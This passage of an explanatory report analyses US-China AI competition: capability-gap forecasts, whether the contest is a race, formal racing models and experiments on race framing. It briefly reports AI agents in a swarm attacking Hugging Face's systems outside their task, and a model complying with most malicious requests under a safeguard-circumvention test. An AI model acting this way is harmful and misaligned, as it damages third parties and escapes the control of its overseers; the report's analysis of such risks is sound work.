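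Extrapolating the trend would predict that the follower never catches up, because both countries are improving by 14 points a year. The causal model can account for a policy change before it appears in the scores. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the numbers. If compute accounted for only 2 of the 14 points, the extra chips would add 1 point a year and the follower would take six years to catch up.

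Published causal forecasts often stop before estimating the effect on AI models. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that looser American export rules could give China's domestic AI compute a two-to-three-year boost in 2026 alone. Turning this claim about chips into one about models would require knowing how many points or months of capability the extra chips would add.

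Talent is even harder to quantify. Cady and Etzioni warned in 2019 that American obstacles to foreign students and scholars would probably speed up China's rise, but their trend lines did not include this effect. On automated research, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asks experts how much AI will speed up its own development. Answers to such questions could be one input to a forecast, although they would be opinions rather than measurements.

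Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models, and argues that America and its allies will keep their lead largely by not helping China catch up. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the export controls it favors. Also, nobody can score a scenario as a forecast unless it has a probability attached.

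Causal forecasts can make predictions that are testable before one country overtakes the other. If chips are the main limit, tighter controls should delay Chinese models within months. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. This fits the theory, but one company's delay is weak evidence, and American companies were then also making their models harder to distill, which could also have contributed.

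### What a checkable forecast must specify

A forecast that one country will overtake another is checkable only if it specifies:

- the measure, the data source and the version of the method;
- which countries or companies count, including how to treat Hong Kong, joint papers and models that the public can't use;
- the date of the crossing, and how long to wait for late data such as citations;
- the margin, what happens in a tie, and whether one day in the lead is enough;
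- a probability;
- who decides the answer, and what they should do if the source changes or disappears.

The last point already affects scaling01's forecast for late 2027. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since July, so nobody can check the forecast on the original scale unless someone recalculates the old version. scaling01 also forecasts that a Chinese model will reach 161 points on the ECI by about March 7, 2027, with a 90% range from December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027. This forecast is much easier to check, but its range covers only the uncertainty in the fitted line and doesn't allow for a break in the trend.

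A complete forecast about leadership might read: "On December 31, 2027, the best publicly available model from a company based in mainland China or Hong Kong will score at least two points higher on the ECI than the best such model from a company based in the United States, according to scores that Epoch AI publishes on its website using its December 2026 method. If Epoch AI no longer publishes scores using that method, the forecast is void."

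The best American score was 174 in November 2026 and, at 14 points a year, would be about 190 by then. To score two points above that, Chinese models would have to gain about 24 points a year, twice their recent rate, from Kimi K3's 157 in July 2026. A probability of around 5% seems reasonable, mostly to allow for a break in one of the trends.

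## When competition is a race, and what models of racing predict

Losing first place harms a country much more in some competitions than in others. The second-largest steel producer can still use its steel, but the second company to invent a drug may find that the first already holds the patent. To tell such cases apart, it helps to ask whether there is a finish line, whether rank decides the payoff, and whether each side changes its behavior in response to the other.

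| Kind of competition | Finish line | Does rank decide the payoff? | Does each side react to the other? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | None | Only partly | Sometimes | Two countries' steel industries |
| Innovation race | One for each invention | Largely, for that invention | Usually | Two companies seeking the same patent |
| Arms race | None | Relative strength matters | Yes, and the reactions drive the buildup | The British and German navies before 1914 |
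| Race to a decisive capability | One | Almost entirely | Yes | The first atomic bomb, as American scientists saw it in 1942 |

Despite its name, an arms race has no finish line. Two countries can keep building ships for decades without either one winning.

### Commercial, military and general AI

Commercial AI is mostly a rivalry, with many small innovation races inside it. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, profit drives the leading companies, and revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. A company can do well without the best model. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that in 2025 Chinese open models had 41% of the downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This was a larger share than American ones had, although American models performed better. Downloads are free, so this share reflects popularity, not profit.

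Governments also have other motives. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, argue that the term "arms race" distorts how AI develops and suggest "geopolitical innovation race" instead. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary of their longer study, says that states mix economic and security interests with a desire for status, and rarely take opportunities to cooperate. This desire for status makes the competition more like a race, because prestige depends on rank even when the economic benefits don't.

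Military AI is harder to classify as a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by competition between them. Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year normal and growth of more than 10% a sign of an arms race. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, and concludes there was no AI arms race.

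That test relies on total spending, which can't reveal an arms race in a single technology. If the $5 billion had doubled in a year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%. The growth of military AI spending would be a better measure, but AI systems are harder to count than ships. The $5 billion figure is also six years old, and Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) describes a large increase since then.

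Scharre's argument about how countries react to each other is stronger. He thinks military AI is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. If one army lets machines decide when to fire because they are faster, its rivals may have to do the same, and they could all end up with less control over a war and no advantage. Automated trading has caused similar problems in financial markets, where prices have collapsed within minutes, but regulators there can halt trading, and nobody has that authority in a war.

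Scharre also worries that militaries will rush their testing. For example, the developers of the V-22 Osprey ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The case is good evidence that haste causes accidents. It is much weaker evidence that international competition causes haste, because the program's manager blamed the reduced testing on a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

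Only the competition to build advanced general AI might be a race to a decisive capability. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whichever country first builds something like AGI wins. The Trump administration titled its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", which Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. Critics writing in Lawfare say there is no finish line, because dangerous military AI capabilities keep accumulating. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also says the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, although the company wants the United States to stay well ahead.

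Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, goes further and calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He co-wrote the study behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces how technology companies promoted the idea. The companies' interest in the idea doesn't make it false, so the argument for racing has to be judged on its premises.

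### The four premises of the case for racing

The case needs four premises:

1. Being first brings a lasting advantage.
2. The rival seeks the same prize and is close.
3. National policy can change who gets there first.
4. The benefit of winning exceeds the risk that haste adds.

All four have to be true, but people rarely defend them all. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* similarly criticizes discussions for focusing on whether there is a race and leaving the other assumptions unstated.

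### Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, a lead could last because a country with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models can then help build their successors. A government could also start using a model's new hacking or drone-coordination skills within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Beijing could have used it to find unknown flaws in American infrastructure.

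The main objection is that leads in AI don't last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the most popular model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Small models from Alibaba that run on a phone now perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. oiip's *The Great AI Game* also finds that open models keep catching up to the frontier within months. Even the nuclear comparison supports racing less than it seems to, since the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

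People who accept the premise can reply that a temporary lead may have permanent effects. A country that uses a better model to break into its rival's military networks in March still benefits even if the rival has an equally good model by October. Popularity among programmers is also a poor guide to a model's military value, and companies now withhold some of their most dangerous models.

It is therefore plausible that being first brings some months of real military advantage. The stronger claim, that the advantage becomes permanent, has much less support, because it would require the follower to stay short of compute or the leader to do something irreversible before the follower catches up.

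### Whether China seeks the same prize

China is certainly close, with models about seven months behind. It is much less clear whether China is racing for AGI, and the answer may differ between its companies and its government.

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called it the company's goal in a 2024 interview, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's primary objective. Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese labs worry about falling further behind because they lack compute. One executive at a big Chinese cloud company said the impact of supplying American chips to China would be "huge, really huge". These remarks suggest that the companies care about reaching the frontier. But a company can want AGI without expecting to get it first, and Alibaba's Justin Lin thought it unlikely that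 a Chinese company would soon overtake the American leaders.

The Chinese government's documents mostly concern adoption. China could meet the 2030 goals of the State Council's 2017 plan without building AGI first. The council's AI+ guidelines of August 2025 aim for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool.

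Anthropic sees more ambition, pointing to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese strategists who hope that "intelligentization" will help their armed forces catch up with and surpass America's. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that China wants military AI, but not necessarily that it is pursuing AGI, since an army can use drone swarms without it.

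China's use of its chips is also modest evidence that its government isn't in an all-out race for AGI. A government in such a race would probably gather its best chips in a few huge data centers, but many of China's domestic chips sit in small clusters. Poor planning by local officials could explain that instead. Even Aschenbrenner wrote that China would have a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that it hadn't yet.

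Supporters of racing often argue that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they use this claim to dismiss diplomacy. If the claim is wrong, American racing could turn China into the rival used to justify it. Some evidence supports the claim. China's 2017 plan already referred to a first-mover advantage, and Anthropic points out that Beijing's big chip programs began years before American export controls.

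China's reaction to a proposed slowdown also doesn't settle whether the country is racing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development. The Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called this an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A country would say this if it were racing, but also if it merely distrusted an American company that supports chip controls.

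There is strong evidence that Chinese labs are trying to reach the frontier, but weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI first. The state could start racing quickly, because the labs already exist and it could give them more compute.

### Whether policy can change who gets there first

Most people who accept this premise focus on chips. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether Chinese companies stay near the frontier depends on how many chips they can get. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that stricter controls, together with measures against distillation, might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

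The objection is that Chinese companies have stayed close despite the controls. Kumari reports that they have found ways to get more out of limited compute, for example by improving the efficiency of parts of the attention mechanism, a central component of language models. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. It attributes much of China's success to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centers and distillation, all of which policy might reduce.

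That reply is reasonable, but it mostly supports the claim that policy can change the length of the American lead. Lengthening the lead from seven months to 18 doesn't change who gets there first if the United States would have been first anyway. The premise as stated requires a real chance that China would otherwise overtake the United States. A longer lead may be enough for someone who wants to use the extra time for safety.

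### Whether winning is worth the added risk

Aschenbrenner defends the fourth premise by arguing that a lead makes AI safer. In a tight race, he argues, each side would have to abandon caution, so every month of lead gives the leader time to be careful. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI tested models using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

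This argument for having a lead holds only if the leading country uses some of that lead to make AI safer, rather than using all of it to go faster. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the time has come to use it. He thinks AI's ability to build better AI could grow faster than people's ability to control it. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, which had nothing to do with their task. He fears that a similar swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. Amodei still accepts much of the case for racing. Kumari reports that he thinks American companies can safely slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

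The lead that matters here is how long China would take to catch up. If the best American model is 12 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Chinese models gain 12 points a year, American companies could stop completely for a year before China caught up. If they instead slowed from 14 points a year to 7, the gap would close by 5 points a year and last almost two and a half years.

Arithmetic also shows what the fourth premise depends on. Suppose an American success is worth 1 to the United States, a Chinese success 0.5 and a disaster 0. If the United States is careful, it has a 70% chance of being first, and the risk of disaster is 5% whoever wins. If it races, its chance of being first rises to 90%.

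- Careful: 0.95 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.81
- Racing, with a 10% risk of disaster: 0.90 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86

Racing is better here unless it raises the risk of disaster above 15%. But if a Chinese success is worth 0.9 to the United States, racing is justified only if it adds less than about two percentage points of risk. Whether to race therefore depends heavily on how bad a Chinese win would be.

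It also depends on China's response. If China speeds up too, the American chance of being first may fall back to 70% while the risk of disaster stays at 10%. The value is then 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77, which is worse than if neither country had raced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, since it depends on how carefully people build AI. Formal models of racing are attempts to predict how careful those people will choose to be.

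### How the model in "Racing to the Precipice" works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is set by chance, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

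The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose both choose the same safety level s, so each has a 50% chance of winning, and one then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

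1. The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, because that is the chance that its capability was behind its rival's by less than ε.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is ε × se/μ.
3. In the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/2.
4. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e).

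If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would be much better off at a safety of 0.8, but a team that then cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so each has a reason to cut.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to that level without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety of Δ/e, with a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 against a bitter enemy (e = 1) and 0.6 against a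 milder rival (e = 0.5).

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. When there are two teams, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they can win only by skimping on safety.

### How enmity, numbers and knowledge change the risk

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

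| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk, because a team that doesn't much mind losing has less reason to gamble. A higher maximum capability also lowers the risk, since skill then matters more than cutting corners.

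More teams usually mean more risk. When nobody knows any team's capability and the maximum capability is 2, going from two bitterly opposed teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

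In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, telling them about their rivals' raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the second row but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the third. In the model, then, knowing about rivals is dangerous only under some conditions, though people often cite it for the claim that such knowledge is dangerous in general.

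In the model, teams could also benefit from sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. In the extended model, companies become more willing to join such an agreement as the race becomes more dangerous, because they have more to lose without one.

### What happens if the best team doesn't always win

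In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome uncertain. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

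Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. It also determines whether public information about capabilities makes the race safer. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end.

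Two other results matter for AI. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each benefits less from its own caution. A state also becomes less careful when its rival is less worried about disasters. If Chinese labs are as careless as Anthropic says, American labs may therefore become more careless too.

The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy made the missile race of the 1950s worse, because the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Yet the United States had over 1,000 by 1965, which fits poorly with the prediction that countries compete less when they learn that one has a large lead. The Soviet launch of the first satellite in 1957 fits the model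 better, since the Americans learned from it that they were behind in a close contest and launched their own satellite four months later.

The effect of a wider gap on safety may depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap increases risk when hostility is high. A follower that is otherwise certain to lose may prefer a dangerous gamble.

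### Which assumptions the results depend on

The most important assumption may be that each unit of safety reduces capability by a full unit. Suppose it reduces capability by only half a unit, perhaps because careful testing also makes a system work better. In the first example, cutting safety by ε would then raise a team's chance of winning by only ε/(2μ), and its safety would be μ/e instead of μ/(2e). With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. Scharre gives some reason to expect a loss of less than a full unit, since armed forces want weapons that are reliable and under their control.

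The 2013 model also assumes that only the first team wins a prize, which is also the first premise of the case for racing. If several countries can profit from AI at once, coming second does a country less harm, and enmity is lower. Political changes such as a trade deal or a joint research project can also lower enmity.

A further assumption is that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the danger grows as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing isn't, so the firms can hold back without a treaty or a regulator. In between, either outcome can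 last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Firms may not slow down until the risk of disaster is very high. Suppose profits grow by 30% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both keep pace with safety research, and racing carries the same risk of disaster every year. Two tied firms would then do better at the slower pace only if that yearly risk was above about 15%, since 1.3 × 0.85 ≈ 1.1. The threshold is this high because the firms in this model lose only future profits in a disaster. A government that counted its citizens' lives would slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

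Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the cost of safety for real AI developers, so the percentages in these models show only whether a change raises or lowers the risk, not how large the risk is.

### What the models imply for publishing measured gaps

When an organization like CAISI publishes the gap between American and Chinese AI models, it makes more information about the two countries' relative positions public. Whether that is safer depends on how hostile the countries are, how much a small lead matters and whether each country can respond to the other. Models of racing therefore don't support a general rule for or against publishing.

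If CAISI published results only when they showed a reassuringly wide gap, readers would soon learn that silence meant a close race. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to publish before it knows the result.

The figures also need to be accurate. In the model with public information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If both sides believe a report that wrongly puts the gap at 0.15, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.15. Reports that the gap has "effectively closed" could reduce safety in the same way if the leader is still several months ahead.

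Published gaps also don't quite measure capability in the models' sense, because a company's test scores reflect both its skill and how much time it spent on precautions. A follower can therefore seem to catch up by skipping safety work. If the leader mistakes this gain for greater skill, it may cut its own precautions more than it needs to.

The two countries probably learn little from scores for released models, because each can test the other's products. They know much less about unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. This is almost the opposite of the usual lesson from the 2013 model. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that speeds up.

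The first step in Amodei's plan would address hidden progress by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to admit them, and Altman has said OpenAI will too, but no Chinese company is known to have made a similar promise.

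## How race language affects opinion and judgement

In formal models of racing, the danger depends partly on how hostile the rivals are and how close they think the contest is, and language could change both. Race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries in which being first is what matters, and critics worry it leads people to accept risks they would otherwise reject.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations stand out. In a well-known 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first program was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to the second, a gamble with the same average result. When the first program was described as one under which 400 people would die, which is the same outcome, 22% preferred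 it.

### Separating a frame from information

The statement "We are in a race with China" frames AI development as a contest, while "The best Chinese models are about seven months behind" gives information that someone can accept without thinking that being first matters. Politicians often say both at once, so if a speech changes people's minds, it is hard to know whether the framing or the information changed them.

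To isolate the frame, researchers would give everyone the same facts, vary only the wording, and assign people to a version at random. One group might read that the United States and China "are both developing AI", and another that they "are in a race to develop AI". Both groups would then say whether the government should require safety tests that delay new models. Because chance decides who reads which version, the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Two more groups could read the same sentences plus the seven-month figure, to show the effect of the information. The results might look like this invented example:

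| Support for safety tests | Without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 70% | 66% |
| Race wording | 62% | 58% |

Here the race wording lowers support by eight points whether or not people see the figure, and the figure lowers it by four points under either wording. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about six points, so comparing two groups could detect the effect of the wording but not that of the figure.

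Even this design doesn't separate the two perfectly, because some readers will infer from the word "race" that China is close behind. Researchers can check for this by asking people afterwards how far behind they think China is.

### How common race language is

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) covers more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It looks for a "competition frame", which describes AI development as a race between governments or companies. The number of articles with this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to argue for change or criticized it. In the United States, those who used it to argue for change most often came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department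 of Defense.

For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or about one for every 74 AI articles. The other three frames they looked for were much less common. They found 688 uses of a world without work, 670 of an economic gold rush and 480 of killer robots. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames.

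The count could be too low or too high. Imbrie and colleagues searched for terms such as "arms race", "battle" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so they would miss race language in the next sentence. But they also counted competition between companies. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 uses, compared with 105 for The New York Times. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, add 129, so about 30% of the total comes from press releases. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often journalists describe a race between nations. The data also end two years before ChatGPT came out. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) presents a classifier built to find these expressions automatically, and such software could bring the counts up to date.

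Race language may matter more in official settings than in newspapers, because officials make the decisions. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analyzes 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and finds that they paid minimal attention to events or indicators that emphasized social and ethical concerns. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", which ties AI to American innovation, business and democracy. It argues that this theme leaves little room for criticism. A close reading of the hearings can show how speakers used this language, but not whether it changed any senator's opinion.

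Some companies have also paid to spread the message. Transformer describes a full-page newspaper advertisement by Scale AI, an American company that prepares AI training data and sells to the military.

### An early experiment on arms-race messages

The first large experiment on this subject was by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published it in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told all 2,000 of their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter of the respondents read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

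- a nationalist one, in which a national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

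The articles mostly made little difference, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure probably refers to the average strength of agreement, not the share of people who agreed. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either statement.

The Musk result may be partly luck. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three articles against two statements. If none of the articles had any effect and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. It is also odd that the Hawking article, which gave the same warning about war, did not have a similar effect. Perhaps people found Musk more persuasive, or its appeal to common humanity distracted them from the danger.

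A more basic limitation is that every respondent, including those in the comparison group, had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore cannot measure the effect of calling AI competition a race, only the effect of further arguments on people already told there is one. The nationalist article may have done little because the opening sentence had already influenced respondents.

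On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. The correlation was still very weak, at −0.12, among those who read the Musk article. Most people evidently didn't see military investment and cooperation as opposites.

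### More recent experiments

Later experiments come closer to testing race language, but none of them isolates it.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points, to 33%. That is a large change, but the poll had no comparison group, and people asked the same question again right after a warning may guess what the pollster hopes to hear. Even after the warning, 50% still preferred limits on AI development.

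*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 pilot study by Zhang and Zu, described a technology to 199 Americans and varied who owned it. Some read that the owner was a country "competing with our country on an international scale". Average support for the government encouraging the technology's use was 3.5 for advanced domestic technology, 2.9 for technology from a friendly country and 2.6 for technology from a competitor. But one of the study's regressions suggests that people preferred the competitor's technology to the friendly country's. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that people prefer domestic technology, but weak evidence that the word "competing" affects their opinion.

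The clearest result comes from a randomized online experiment in China, described in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*. Some internet users read a reminder of the two countries' competition in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, which the researchers attribute to nationalism. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since men and graduates differ from other people in many ways. The reminders also provided information in addition to framing the issue, because some readers may not have known about the sanctions or been thinking about them.

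People who would normally protect their privacy gave some of it up when they thought about a foreign rival, and critics of race language fear the same will happen with safety rules.

A crisis may not push people in the same direction. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a test on 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of the online forum LessWrong. About half first imagined being president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. They tended to give higher probabilities than the others that the two countries would cooperate. With about 21 people in each group, the test could distinguish only a very large difference from chance, and it measured whether people expected cooperation, not whether they wanted it.

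### What people want when they hear both sides

Opinion polls show how much people's answers depend on the question, but not what causes their views. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. In it, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37% rated it ten. RAND concludes that the public agrees with the White House that the United States should win the race.

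RAND's poll question about AI leadership didn't mention any trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Change Research, reports an April 2026 poll in which 2,702 voters had to choose between safety and the lead. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. The two polls don't contradict each other, since people can value leadership highly and still value safety more. A politician who cites only RAND's result to support weaker rules is therefore reading too much into it.

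Many Americans also have the facts wrong, at least about the best models. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many people said China is more advanced in developing AI as said the United States is, though many were unsure. In Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey, 52% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of the United States. Telling people the measured gap might therefore make them less worried about China, though a politician would probably cite the same figure to create urgency. GovAI called for research on the effect of accurate information, and such a study would be easy to run.

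### Officials, Europeans and people who fall behind

Officials are harder to recruit than the public, and may react differently to race language because they know more and have positions to defend. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) did survey local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023, but they asked about AI's effects and regulation and did not set out to compare ways of describing competition.

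European evidence is similarly indirect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and finds that support for regulating AI is highest in China, Britain and the United States, and somewhat lower in Germany. Its experiment varied the features of the regulation but not how the rivalry was described. Still, the high support in China and the United States suggests that living in one of the two main competing countries doesn't turn people against regulation.

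In *Survey: How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?*, 60.7% of the students surveyed at elite Chinese universities said AI will not be developed safely unless China and the United States work together.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about behavior rather than opinion, from a game in which pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, both players saw each other's progress, earnings and accumulated risk, then simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which fits the models in which a losing team gambles. But every pair was in a race, so the game shows how people react to their position in a race, not to the word "race". The researchers varied the risk of a setback but did not assign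 who fell behind, so differences between the players could also explain part of the pattern.

If the result carries over to real developers, telling them they are losing could be more dangerous than telling them they are racing. A false report that a rival has pulled ahead might then do harm even if it is worded neutrally.

### Three dangers of race language

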